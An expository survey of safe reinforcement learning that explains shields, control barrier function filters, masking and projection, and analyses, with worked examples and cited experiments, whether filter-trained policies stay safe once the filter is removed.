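# Safety of shield-trained reinforcement learning policies after the shield is removed

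## Shields, safety filters and the test of removing them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Errors are a problem when the agent drives a car or flies a drone, so engineers often add a safety filter, a second program that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks or replaces the dangerous ones. A shield is a safety filter computed from a model of the environment and a formal safety rule. With a good filter, an agent can complete training without a collision. Running the filter after training, however, requires a model, current information about everything nearby, and computing time at every step. For a team of 20 robots, *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports 16.9 milliseconds per decision,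 a third of the time available. These requirements are a reason to switch the filter off once training ends, which raises the question of whether the trained policy is safe without it.

Theorists model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (such as the drone's position and speed), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. This sum has no separate term for safety. A designer can subtract points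 for a crash, but then the agent has to crash, usually many times, before the penalty changes its behaviour.

When a filter is in place, each step has a proposed action, which the policy chooses, and an executed action, which reaches the environment. The two are usually the same. An intervention is a step at which the filter blocks or changes the proposed action.

### Three kinds of filter

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built shields from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its operators include "always" and "at the next step", so it can express "never collide" as "always no collision" and can also express rules about timing. Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, the outflow is at most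 1 litre a second, and the valve, once switched, must keep its setting for three seconds. Checking only the next second would fail, because if the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, the tank can fill to 100 in the three seconds before the valve can close. The shield therefore bars opening the valve above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could leave the tank empty three seconds later.

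To find such limits, the software treats the problem as a game between the agent and an environment that always makes the worst possible move. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how the computation runs backwards. It starts with the set of states that break the rule and repeatedly adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond with a move that leads into the set, until there are no more to add. The remaining states form the winning region, where the agent always has at least one action that keeps it inside, however the environment behaves. The shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent in this region.

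If a gust of wind could conceivably push a drone into a wall from anywhere, a worst-case shield may permit nothing at all. A probabilistic shield tolerates a small risk instead. For state s and action a it computes

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, k − 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and m(s′, k − 1) is the lowest probability of a violation within the following k − 1 steps that any policy could achieve from s′. The shield blocks the action if this risk exceeds a threshold δ. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a horizon of 15 steps and a threshold of 0.05. In some states every action is over the threshold, and their shield then permits only the least risky ones; the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) permits whatever lies within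 a fixed margin of the safest action. An earlier design by Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, has a relative threshold from the start: it permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the smallest risk available. With δ = 1 only the safest actions survive, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. A relative threshold, as *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, always leaves the agent at least one action.

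The formula is optimistic because m is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step onwards. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a chain of states in which one action has a 10% chance of disaster and the other has none. The safety rule allows a total risk of 10% over four steps, but the shield permits the risky action at every step because the agent could still act perfectly afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of disaster.

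*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield design removes this difficulty entirely. Suppose an agent has an equal chance of reaching either of two states, each state offers one harmless and one disastrous action, and the probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one state stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both does not. The two policies can look identical on any single path, and a shield can base its decisions only on that path. So it must either let some unsafe policies through or interfere with some safe ones. Experiments therefore need to count violations with a probabilistic shield in place too, rather than assume there are none.

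Robots move continuously, and for them engineers often use a control barrier function (CBF), a function h of the state that is non-negative in the safe set. For two disc-shaped robots, Gadipudi and colleagues take the distance between the centres, minus the two radii, minus a margin. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require of the motion that

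dh/dt ≥ −α · h

with α a positive constant in the simplest case. Far from danger h may fall quickly; as h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as well. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0) · e^(−αt), so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. Earlier formulations demanded that h never decrease at all, which Ames and colleagues thought too restrictive well inside the safe set, where a robot has room to move closer to things.

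Given a proposed command u′, the CBF filter then finds the closest command u that satisfies the inequality for every obstacle, wall and neighbour, by minimising ½‖u − u′‖². For a large class of systems each inequality is linear in u, which makes this a quadratic program that computers can solve fast enough for real-time control. For example, if α = 1 per second and a robot that sets its own velocity has h = 2 metres of clearance, it may approach the obstacle at up to 2 metres per second. If the policy proposes 3 metres per second towards the obstacle and 1 sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 2 and leaves the sideways speed at 1. It leaves a proposal to approach at 1.5 unchanged. The guarantee is weaker for robots that command acceleration rather than velocity. A robot already coasting towards an obstacle may have no available acceleration that satisfies the inequality, and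 in such cases Gadipudi and colleagues let the filter violate it, with a penalty for doing so.

All three kinds depend on a model of the environment. Könighofer and colleagues stress that the shield does not protect against hazards the model leaves out.

### Masks and corrections

A filter can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A mask acts before, removing the forbidden actions so that the agent picks from the rest. For a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, the usual mask sets the forbidden ones to zero and rescales the others. If three actions have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the mask bars the first, the remaining two get 60% and 40%. A correcting filter acts after the agent chooses and overrides the choice if necessary. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of correction. Replacement substitutes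 some safe action, such as a random one or the output of an emergency controller. Projection substitutes the safe action nearest to the proposed one, as a CBF filter does. The same shield can often be used either way. A mask can allow the actions that a correcting shield would leave alone, and a mask becomes a correcting shield once someone specifies the replacements.

The difference matters when the shield is removed, because a mask hides the weight the network gives to barred actions. In the example above, the agent never proposes the barred action, so there is no intervention to record, yet the network still gives that action a weight of 50%. Without the mask, that weight affects the agent's choice again. How large such weights become depends on how the learning update treats refused actions.

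### What the guarantee covers

Heck and colleagues treat a shield as a transformation T that turns a policy π into the policy T(π) that runs. A shield is strongly safe if T(π) is safe for every π, including one that acts at random or steers toward the wall whenever it can. Because this holds for careful and reckless policies alike, a record without safety violations behind such a shield is evidence about the executed actions but not about the actions π proposed.

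A shield allows a policy π if T(π) = π, which means that the shield never changes the policy's actions. Such a policy behaves identically without the shield, so the guarantee still holds after removal. For any other policy the guarantee lapses, but the policy may still be safe. A checking procedure can generally verify only some of the safe actions, so many of the shield's interventions may have been unnecessary.

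In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treat the filter as part of the environment, so that an action has the consequences and the reward of whatever the filter turns it into. They prove that training in this filtered environment never leaves the safe set, and that a policy that is optimal there earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original environment, provided the same filter runs at deployment. The filter is still needed then because an optimal policy may propose unsafe actions. If the filter converts "drive into the wall" into "stop short of it", both proposals bring the same reward, and an optimal policy may choose either. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) use the term "action aliasing" for this effect, in which several proposed actions become the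 same executed action. They note that the agent in such a set-up learns an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded environment.

Many filter designers leave the filter on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues advise keeping the shield active even if the agent was punished for every refused action, because the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, accept that an agent may grow dependent on its filter and see no problem as long as the filter stays. Dependence is close to being the aim in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), where robot policies learn to cooperate with the filter and each is deployed with the same filter it trained with. These choices don't show that a filter-trained policy is dangerous without its filter, a question that theory leaves open and experiments have to answer.

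### Four cells

An experiment on removal has two switches, the filter during training and the filter during the test, and so four combinations.

| | Test without the filter | Test with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without the filter** | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Filter added after training |
| **Trained with the filter** | Unfiltered deployment of a filter-trained policy | Filter on throughout |

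Testing a filter-trained policy with the filter on and then off measures how much it still relies on the filter. Comparing the same policy with an ordinary agent, with no filter on either, measures whether filtered training made the agent behave more or less safely than plain trial and error would have. In this second comparison, the agents usually differ in the penalties they received as well as in whether they trained with a filter, because the ordinary agent was penalized for each crash and a filter-trained agent that never crashed was not. Adding a filter only after training can cause a different problem. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe controllers that keep pushing against a constraint while the filter keeps stopping them, which makes the machine chatter back and forth.

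*ShieldNN* (2020) tested three trained agents that steered a vehicle past randomly placed obstacles. Each agent was run with the filter on and with it off, first with obstacles distributed as in training and then with the obstacles shifted. The shift is a separate variable, because an agent that hits obstacles in unfamiliar surroundings may be failing because of the surroundings rather than the loss of the filter.

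"Trained with the filter" also covers more than one treatment. In filter-only training, the agent receives no penalty when the filter intervenes. With an intervention penalty, the agent loses reward each time the filter intervenes, either by a fixed amount or in proportion to the correction. Some methods also train the policy on the corrected actions. An experiment that does not specify which treatment it used provides little evidence about filters in general.

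### Frozen policies and continuing learners

Most tests stop the agent's learning, turn off the filter, and run the same policy for many episodes. The violation rate is then fixed for that policy and environment, and more episodes only make the estimate more precise. Some agents keep learning after the filter is removed, so their violation rate can change over time. It may jump at removal, then fall as the agent encounters penalties for the first time. An average over a long run can hide that jump, so the number of violations while the rate falls matters more than the final rate.

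*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) treats the shield as a way to give the agent a good start. That makes sense where the shield is overly conservative and entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical. The paper distinguishes sudden removal, after which the agent relies too much on the missing shield, from gradual removal, in which the shield acts only with some probability p that shrinks over time. Gradual removal lets the agent occasionally experience the results of its own bad choices, but it means training without a complete filter and so gives up the guarantee of no violations during learning.

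### Success, violations and interventions

The success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent completes its task, such as reaching a goal or finishing a track. The violation rate measures how often the agent breaks the safety rule. Both rates are needed because a robot can avoid collisions by never moving. In one of Gadipudi and colleagues' test scenes, a competing method had collisions in only 4.7% of episodes but brought none of its robots to their goals.

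The units of the reported rates matter as much. Gadipudi and colleagues count collisions per episode and goals per robot, so the two percentages have different denominators. The same behaviour also gives a much lower violation rate per step than per episode. If steps are independent, a rate of one violation per thousand steps means that about 10% of 100-step episodes and about 63% of 1,000-step episodes contain at least one violation.

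The intervention rate, the share of steps at which the filter blocks or changes a proposed action, is a poor predictor of what will happen without the filter. Filters intervene early, often on actions that would have done no harm, so a policy with a high rate may commit few violations once the filter is removed. A low rate can also mislead, because each intervention puts the agent back on a safe course and the filtered run therefore contains none of the states that would have followed from the blocked action. A single intervention in an episode may have prevented a crash. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use the squared size of the correction to grade how unsafe a proposal was, which distinguishes small corrections from large ones but still describes only filtered runs. A better-matched measure comes from checking the filter's conditions during an unfiltered run without enforcing them. Gadipudi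 and colleagues do this for barrier filters by computing, at each state, how far the policy's own command falls short of the barrier condition, which requires no correction and no quadratic program.

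## What an agent learns about the actions a filter refuses

How often a filter-trained policy proposes unsafe actions depends largely on its update rule, which revises the learning algorithm's estimates after each action. When the filter replaces a proposed action with another, only the executed action produces an outcome, and the designer has to decide which of the two actions to assign that outcome to.

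Q-learning, a standard algorithm for small problems, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After a step that earned reward r and led to state s′, the algorithm computes a target

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ in s′, and moves the entry part of the way towards y. The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry and now and then a random one, in order to explore.

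### Three update rules

The simplest rule updates only the executed action and leaves the entry for the blocked action unchanged. A mask has the same effect, because the agent never selects a masked action and so collects no data about it.

Crediting the proposed action moves both its entry and the executed action's entry towards the target y, as if the proposed action had produced the outcome. Punishing the proposed action still moves the executed action's entry towards y, but moves the proposed action's entry towards a lower target that includes a negative reward.

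When a shield corrects an unsafe action, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent either credit that action with the reward that follows or punish it. If the agent credits unsafe actions, they expect those actions to become part of an optimal policy, and they accept this because the shield replaces each one with a safe action. If the agent punishes them, it can learn that an action was unsafe without suffering the consequences. This does not guarantee a safe final policy, so they keep the shield on in either case.

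The agents could also submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe action on the list, and the agent also updates on the refused ones in the same step, so a list of three allows up to four updates. In a 15-by-9 grid, where a robot had to visit two regions in order while avoiding an opponent, only the agent with three-action lists and no penalty found the best route. Agents that were penalized or proposed one action at a time settled on worse routes. The shield stayed on throughout, so these runs don't measure any benefit of penalties after its removal.

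Alshiekh and colleagues also argue that a shield does not stop a learning algorithm from converging. They combine the shield and the environment into a single Markov decision process, to which the standard convergence results apply as long as the shield picks replacements according to fixed probabilities. But the agent can converge without learning to avoid blocked actions, because in the combined process these actions have the same consequences as their replacements.

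### A state with two actions

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions in some state, "cut" and "detour". Cut leads to disaster. Detour earns a reward of 0 on the first step and 1 on the second, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 its value is 0 + 0.9 · 1 = 0.9. The filter replaces every cut with a detour, so the disaster never occurs in training.

| Update rule | Value of detour | Value of cut | Action with the highest value |
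|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action only, entries start at 0 | 0.9 | 0 | Detour |
| Executed action only, entries start at 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Cut |
| Credit the proposal | 0.9 | 0.9 | Tie |
| Credit the proposal, minus a penalty of 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | Detour |

If the agent updates only the executed action, a blocked action keeps the initial value the designer chose, and the agent's later choice depends on that value. Zero is a common initial value and happens to work here. But in a task where every step has a negative reward, the safe actions have negative values, so a blocked action left at zero has the highest value. The initial value can also affect earlier states if the maximum in the target includes blocked actions. An initial value of 1 then makes the preceding state worth 0.9 instead of 0.81.

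Crediting the proposed action with the replacement's outcome gives both actions the same value, so small estimation errors or the order of the actions in the program decide which one the agent proposes. With an exact table, any positive penalty on refused proposals would break the tie, because the agent can propose the replacement itself and get the same outcome without the penalty. But a penalty of 0.05 would lower the value of cut only to 0.85, and a neural network's estimates can easily be wrong by more than 0.05.

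None of the values for cut reflects the disaster. If an unfiltered agent received −10 for the disaster, its value for cut would fall to −10, far below any value in the table.

### From proposals to violations

With the filter on, every rule in the table produces the same record of no violations. Without it, each proposed cut is a violation. If the agent proposes cut with probability p on each visit, and an episode offers ten independent visits, the share of episodes with at least one violation is

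1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

An agent that proposes the action *cut* on half of its visits commits a violation in 99.9% of episodes. An agent that proposes it on 2% of visits still commits one in about 18% of episodes. To commit violations in fewer than 1% of episodes, the agent would have to propose *cut* on no more than about one visit in a thousand.

Both of these values of p can arise from the table if the agent chooses by the Boltzmann rule, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where the temperature T controls how random the choice is. Alshiekh and colleagues used this rule for a simulated car. When the Q-values tie, the agent chooses cut with a probability of 50%. With a penalty of 1 and T = 0.25, the probability falls to 1/(1 + e⁴), or just under 2%. The penalty makes unsafe proposals nearly 28 times rarer, but about one episode in six still contains a violation.

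A deterministic policy always proposes the same action in the same state, so it proposes cut either on every visit or on none. Two training runs that differ only in how they break the tie can therefore have violation rates of 0% and 100%.

The formula assumes that an unsafe action ends in disaster at once. In many tasks it leads first to a dangerous state from which a skilled agent could still recover, but the filter kept such states out of the training data. This gap matters in practice. When Gadipudi and colleagues ran policies for acceleration-controlled robots without a filter, only two policies collided in the training scenes, and both had been trained without a component built around synthetic near-collision states.

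### Action aliasing

Robots usually choose from a continuous range of commands, which is too many to list in a table. Many algorithms instead train two neural networks, an actor that outputs the command and a critic that estimates its value. Markgraf and colleagues compare two places to put a projection filter. In the safe-environment design, the filter is part of the environment, and the critic estimates the value of proposed commands. In the safe-policy design, the filter is the last layer of the actor, so the critic estimates the value of executed commands only, and the learning signal must pass back through the filter to reach the rest of the actor.

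In the earlier example of a robot with 2 metres of clearance, the filter turns proposals to approach the obstacle at 3, 4 or 10 metres per second, with the same sideways speed, into the same approach at 2 metres per second, so the next state and reward are also the same. Markgraf and colleagues prove that this effect, called action aliasing, occurs whenever the safe commands form a convex set, meaning one without dents or holes, because all proposals on a line that leaves the set at right angles to its boundary map to the same boundary point. At a corner, where two limits meet, a wedge of proposals maps to one point.

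In the safe-environment design, aliasing makes the correct value function flat outside the safe set. A deterministic actor improves by following the slope of the critic. Its update is

∇J = E[∇π(s) · ∇q(s, u)]

where J is the expected return, π(s) = u is the proposed command, q is the critic, the first gradient on the right is with respect to the actor's parameters and the second with respect to the command. At an approach speed of 3 metres per second the slope in the approach direction is zero, so the update can adjust the sideways speed but not the approach speed. Suppose the best approach speed were 1.5. An actor that started at 3 would stay at 3, and the robot would go on approaching at 2.

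Markgraf and colleagues reproduced this with a simulated quadrotor drone in one fixed state. After 50 updates on a critic trained on unfiltered data, the actor reached the best safe command. When the filter was part of the environment, the actor's proposals never entered the safe set, and the filter did not correct them to the best safe command.

The safe-policy design avoids the flat critic but has the same problem inside the filter. For approach speed u₁ and sideways speed u₂, the filter computes

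Φ(u₁, u₂) = (min(u₁, 2), u₂)

When u₁ is 3, a small change in u₁ does not alter the filter's output, so the derivative is exactly zero. Multiplying by it removes the part of the learning signal that would have corrected u₁. In the safe-environment design, the critic is an approximation, and its errors can create a slope where the true one is zero. Markgraf and colleagues argue that this can help learning. With TD3, an algorithm that trains deterministic actors, and no measures against aliasing, the safe-environment design earned clearly higher returns on three of their four tasks. But a slope caused by critic error need not point towards the safe set.

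The choice of design makes no difference for a large group of algorithms with random policies. Markgraf and colleagues use A2C as their example. Its critic assigns values only to states, and they prove that the two designs therefore produce identical updates at every step. Each update credits the proposed command with the executed command's result, making the proposed command more likely if that result was better than expected.

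When commands are noisy, crediting the proposed command with the result of the executed one can favour unsafe proposals over safe ones. Suppose faster is always better for the task, the limit is again 2 metres per second, and the policy adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to its intended speed. If it aims at 2, half of its proposals are below the limit and the filter cuts the rest down to it, so the average executed speed is 1.92. If it aims at 2.4, the filter cuts almost every proposal down to the limit, and the average is 1.998. Training without a penalty therefore pushes the intended speed past the limit. Without the filter, a policy that aims at 2.4 exceeds the limit on about 98% of its commands.

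### Penalties for corrections

The usual remedy in the safe-environment design is an intervention penalty, commonly

h = w · ‖u − Φ(u)‖²

which is the squared size of the correction times a weight w. Markgraf and colleagues show that the critic's value then splits into the ordinary task value minus the expected sum of all future penalties. The penalty part slopes towards the safe set where the task part is flat. Because it includes later corrections as well as the present one, it can also steer the actor away from states where it would soon need correcting.

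A reward penalty does not help the safe-policy design, because the signal still has to pass through the filter's zero derivative. Earlier researchers therefore added the size of the correction directly to the actor's training objective. Markgraf and colleagues point out that this term accounts for only the current step and can move a proposal to the boundary of the safe set but no further. They propose a penalty critic, a second critic that estimates the discounted sum of future penalties for the proposed command. Its training target is the present penalty plus γ times its estimate at the next step. This critic's gradient reaches the actor without passing through the filter, and in their illustrations it moves proposals into the interior of the safe set.

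Squaring the correction makes the penalty for small excesses tiny. If the robot starts with 2 metres of clearance and its policy always proposes 0.1 metres per second more than the barrier filter allows, the penalty with w = 1 is 0.01 per step. While the filter is on, the clearance shrinks as 2e^(−t) and never reaches zero. Without the filter, the clearance is 2.1e^(−t) − 0.1, which reaches zero after about three seconds, and the robot enters the forbidden zone at 0.1 metres per second.

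### What penalties did in four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested the designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, holding a quadrotor in position, steering a point-shaped "seeker" past obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each agent seven times and tested each trained agent from ten random starts with the filter on. The table gives the average number of interventions in the safe-environment design, with the return in brackets. Returns closer to zero are better.

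| Task and algorithm | No penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | 0.01 (−11.5) | 0.03 (−13.2) | 0 (−29.3) | 0.07 (−23.3) | 0 (−45.5) |
| Pendulum, A2C | 170 (−177) | 1.0 (−32.9) | 0.5 (−24.6) | 50.8 (−114) | 38.7 (−156) |
| Quadrotor, TD3 | 194 (−49.4) | 170 (−49.8) | 64.2 (−43.8) | 65.6 (−43.3) | 45.9 (−42.8) |
| Quadrotor, A2C | 200 (−66.1) | 162 (−50.5) | 98.3 (−52.8) | 64.0 (−50.3) | 80.2 (−51.5) |
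| Seeker, TD3 | 83.9 (−34.2) | 85.6 (−34.2) | 80.0 (−32.7) | 94.0 (−39.1) | 97.5 (−48.1) |
| Seeker, A2C | 56.9 (−19.5) | 66.4 (−22.0) | 97.4 (−41.3) | 100 (−50.2) | 100 (−56.1) |
| Building, TD3 | 17.2 (−16.1) | 3.1 (−18.7) | 0.4 (−20.0) | 0 (−23.1) | 0 (−20.9) |

An agent trained with only a filter does not always come to depend on it. Without a penalty, TD3 learned to balance the pendulum with almost no interventions. Upright is both the goal of that task and the centre of the safe region, so the agent learned safe behaviour from the reward alone. However, A2C trained on the same task without a penalty had 170 interventions per test.

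Penalties reduced interventions and raised returns on the quadrotor. Even the best setting there left about 46 interventions per test, with a standard deviation of 41, so some of these agents still relied heavily on the filter. For TD3 in the building, a penalty weight of 1 eliminated interventions but lowered returns somewhat.

In the seeker experiments, the heaviest penalties led to more interventions and lower returns with both algorithms. This conflicts with the simple theory, in which an exact table of action values always ranks a penalized blocked action below its replacement, so a larger weight should never lead to more interventions. At least one obstacle always lies between the seeker and its goal, so the best commands for the task are usually unsafe, and Markgraf and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of weighing task performance against safety. A designer who plans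 to remove the filter would therefore have to check that the penalty had worked.

In the safe-policy design, TD3's interventions on the seeker task fell from about 82 to 44 with the extra objective term and to 43 with the penalty critic, both at w = 0.5. On the quadrotor, the extra term at w = 2 improved the return from −66.3 to −49.3 but left 193 interventions. This fits the prediction that the term moves proposals only as far as the boundary, where a small error can trigger the filter. The penalty critic reduced the count to 135. These methods took roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time as the safe-environment design.

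### The case for keeping the filter

This is a problem only for someone who intends to switch the filter off. The strongest argument for leaving it on comes from Oh and colleagues, who prove that filtered training can reach the best safe return without penalizing the agent or giving it any information about the filter.

The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. It also assumes that the environment and the rewards follow fixed rules and that the rewards are bounded. The filter must return a safe action whatever the agent proposes, and it must never change an action that was already safe. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in the starting set.

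The proof compares two equations. In the filtered environment, the best achievable value V of a state s satisfies

V(s) = max over all proposals a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

where φ(s, a) is the action the filter executes. As a runs through every possible proposal, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe actions, because the filter returns nothing else and leaves each of them unchanged. The maximum is therefore the same as the maximum over safe actions in the original environment. Since γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, and the best filtered return equals the best safe return. The theorem also covers imperfect learners: a policy within ε of the best return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best safe return when it runs through the filter.

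Real filters only approximate the perfect one. Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. The car had to reach a goal in one task and drive fast around a circle in the other. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could stop. It had no violations across five training runs per task. The other used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than two methods that trained without a filter. Returns with either filter matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

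This does not contradict Markgraf and colleagues, who also prove that their two designs have the same best achievable return. The theorem concerns the limit of successful training, and a real run can end far from that limit. On the pendulum, for example, the A2C agent scored −177 without a penalty and −24.6 with one.

Two projects from 2026 support keeping the filter on after training. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk on task reward alone, with its actions passing through a learned filter. With the filter still on, the humanoid completed 99.95% of runs safely and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, four-legged robots that trained and played with the same filter won 76.5% of their simulated games. Adding the filter to rival policies only at deployment made them safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4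 percentage points.

The theorem does not extend to removing the filter because it guarantees the safety of only the executed policy, φ(s, π(s)), and its proof uses the learned policy π only through the filter. In the two-action example, "always cut" and "always detour" have the same executed policy. Both are optimal in the filtered environment and satisfy the theorem with ε = 0. Without the filter, "always cut" commits a violation on its first visit, while "always detour" never does.

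A more permissive filter makes this worse in one respect. Unlike a conservative filter, a perfect one blocks only actions that could take the agent out of the safe starting set, and Oh and colleagues prove that no fixed policy is guaranteed to avoid failure from outside this set. Any action that a perfect filter still blocks at the end of training would therefore have put the agent at real risk.

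## A temporal-logic shield switched off in partly observable grid worlds

Steven Carr, Nils Jansen, Sebastian Junges and Ufuk Topcu tested removing a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023). Their agents moved through six small grid worlds without knowing exactly where they were. A shield kept the agents safe for the first 1,000 episodes, and then they continued learning without it.

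### A list of possible states

In a Markov decision process the agent knows the present state. In a partially observable one (POMDP) it receives only an observation, which several states can produce. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, describe a small maze in which three passages lead down from a corridor, one at each end and one in the middle. The middle passage leads to the goal and the outer two to traps. The agent observes only which directions are open, so the three passages look the same from inside.

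An agent in this position can keep a list of the states it might be in, which researchers call the belief support. If it starts in an unknown passage, the list has three entries. One step north takes it to the corridor, where the open directions differ at the left end, the middle and the right end, so the list shrinks to one entry. In general, after action a and observation z, a list B becomes

B′ = { s′ : s′ can follow some s in B under action a, and s′ can produce z }

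This update requires knowing which moves are possible but not how likely they are.

The safety rule has two parts. The agent must have zero probability of ever entering a forbidden state, and it must reach a goal state with probability 1. In temporal logic, this combines an "always" condition with an "eventually" condition, and the combination is called a reach-avoid rule. A list is winning if some policy satisfies the rule from there. The exact probabilities of the states on the list make no difference. If b(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s, then under any fixed policy

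Pr(disaster) = Σ b(s) · Pr(disaster from s)

A sum of nonnegative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so disaster must be impossible from every state on the list. By the same reasoning, the goal must be certain from every state.

The shield permits an action if every list that could result from it is winning. In the maze, an agent that might be in any of the three passages may go north but not south. Because of the second half of the rule, the shield also blocks dead ends, such as a place from which a rover cannot get back to a charging station. The shield does not force the agent to reach the goal, but an agent that keeps trying all the permitted actions will eventually get there, with no limit on the number of steps.

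### Computing the shield

The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of states. One of the six tasks has 37 states but about 1.1 billion lists. Junges and colleagues avoid checking them all by using a logical constraint solver. It searches for a simple policy, one that depends only on the current observation, and for lists from which that policy wins. The program records these lists, adds a fictitious action to the model, and runs the solver again. The action leads straight to the goal from states the policy has solved and to failure from all others.

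Without a shortcut, no simple policy wins from the maze's outer passages, because the agent must go north there but south in the middle passage, which looks identical. Once the solver has solved the corridor, a simple policy can go north and take the shortcut. The search ends when the solver finds nothing new, and it can miss winning lists, which would make the shield stricter than necessary but never unsafe.

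This took between 2 and 167 seconds for each of the six tasks. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) later made the computation more efficient by splitting the model into parts and working on them in parallel.

Because the method ignores probabilities, the designer only needs to know accurately which transitions are possible, but the shield treats a one-in-a-million chance of a crash the same as a 50% chance.

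### Six tasks and five algorithms

| Task | What the agent has to do | What it can observe | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel | Cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of power | Noisy readings of its position and battery | +10 at the goal |
| Evade | Reach a door without being caught by a faster robot | Nearby cells, or the whole grid if it scans instead of moving | +10 at the door |
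| Rocks | Collect a valuable rock, deliver it, and leave dangerous rocks alone | A rock's type, for certain only after testing it from the next cell | +10 for collecting, +10 for delivering, −10 for a dangerous rock |
| Intercept | Meet a robot before it leaves by one of two exits | Nearby cells and a central corridor | +1,000 for meeting it, −1,000 if it escapes, −1 per step |
| Avoid | Reach the opposite corner without being caught by patrolling robots | Partial information about the robots' positions | +1,000 at the goal, −1,000 if caught, −1 per step |
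| Obstacle | Leave a maze of traps from an uncertain starting point | Only whether the present cell is a trap or the exit | +1,000 at the exit, −1,000 in a trap, −1 per step |

The researchers trained agents with five algorithms. REINFORCE runs a whole episode, then makes the actions in it more or less likely depending on the return. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, and DDQN is a variant that corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values. PPO limits each policy update to a small change. SAC adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, and here it also had a memory of earlier observations. REINFORCE agents trained for 5,000 episodes and the others for 100,000 steps. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps in most tasks.

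The shield masked barred actions, and the agents received no penalty connected with them, so the shielded phase was filter-only training. The REINFORCE update never directly changes a barred action's weight, because it depends on the chosen action's probability after rescaling, which doesn't include that weight. The weight can still drift because the network shares parameters across states.

Shielding made the rewards easier to find. In Obstacle, a random agent without the shield crashed after about 12 steps, while one with the shield reached the exit after about 47. In Evade, the shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the door from about 1% to 8%. The shield may therefore both keep an agent safe and let it succeed early enough to learn from the success.

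### Switching it off while learning continues

In the main removal experiment, the agent trained with the shield for 1,000 of its 5,000 episodes. The researchers then either removed the shield at once or applied it with a probability p that fell from 1 to 0. They reduced p "by learning rate α" but did not report how many episodes the decline took. If the decline was slow, the shield was still blocking some unsafe actions for many episodes after the switch-off began.

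The reduction in p did not depend on the agent's performance. Könighofer and colleagues, who cite this work, describe a shield that relaxes its constraints as the agent becomes more proficient.

The agent kept learning after the shield was removed, and it could now walk into a trap, lose 1,000 points and adjust its behaviour. The researchers did not freeze the policy at episode 1,000 and test it without the shield. Their final violation counts come after up to 4,000 further episodes of unshielded practice, so they cannot show how dangerous the agent was at the moment of removal.

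The amount of correction the agent received also depended on the task. Four tasks have explicit negative rewards for failure. In Refuel and Evade, the only rewards listed are for reaching the goal, so an agent that crashed lost only the chance to earn 10 points.

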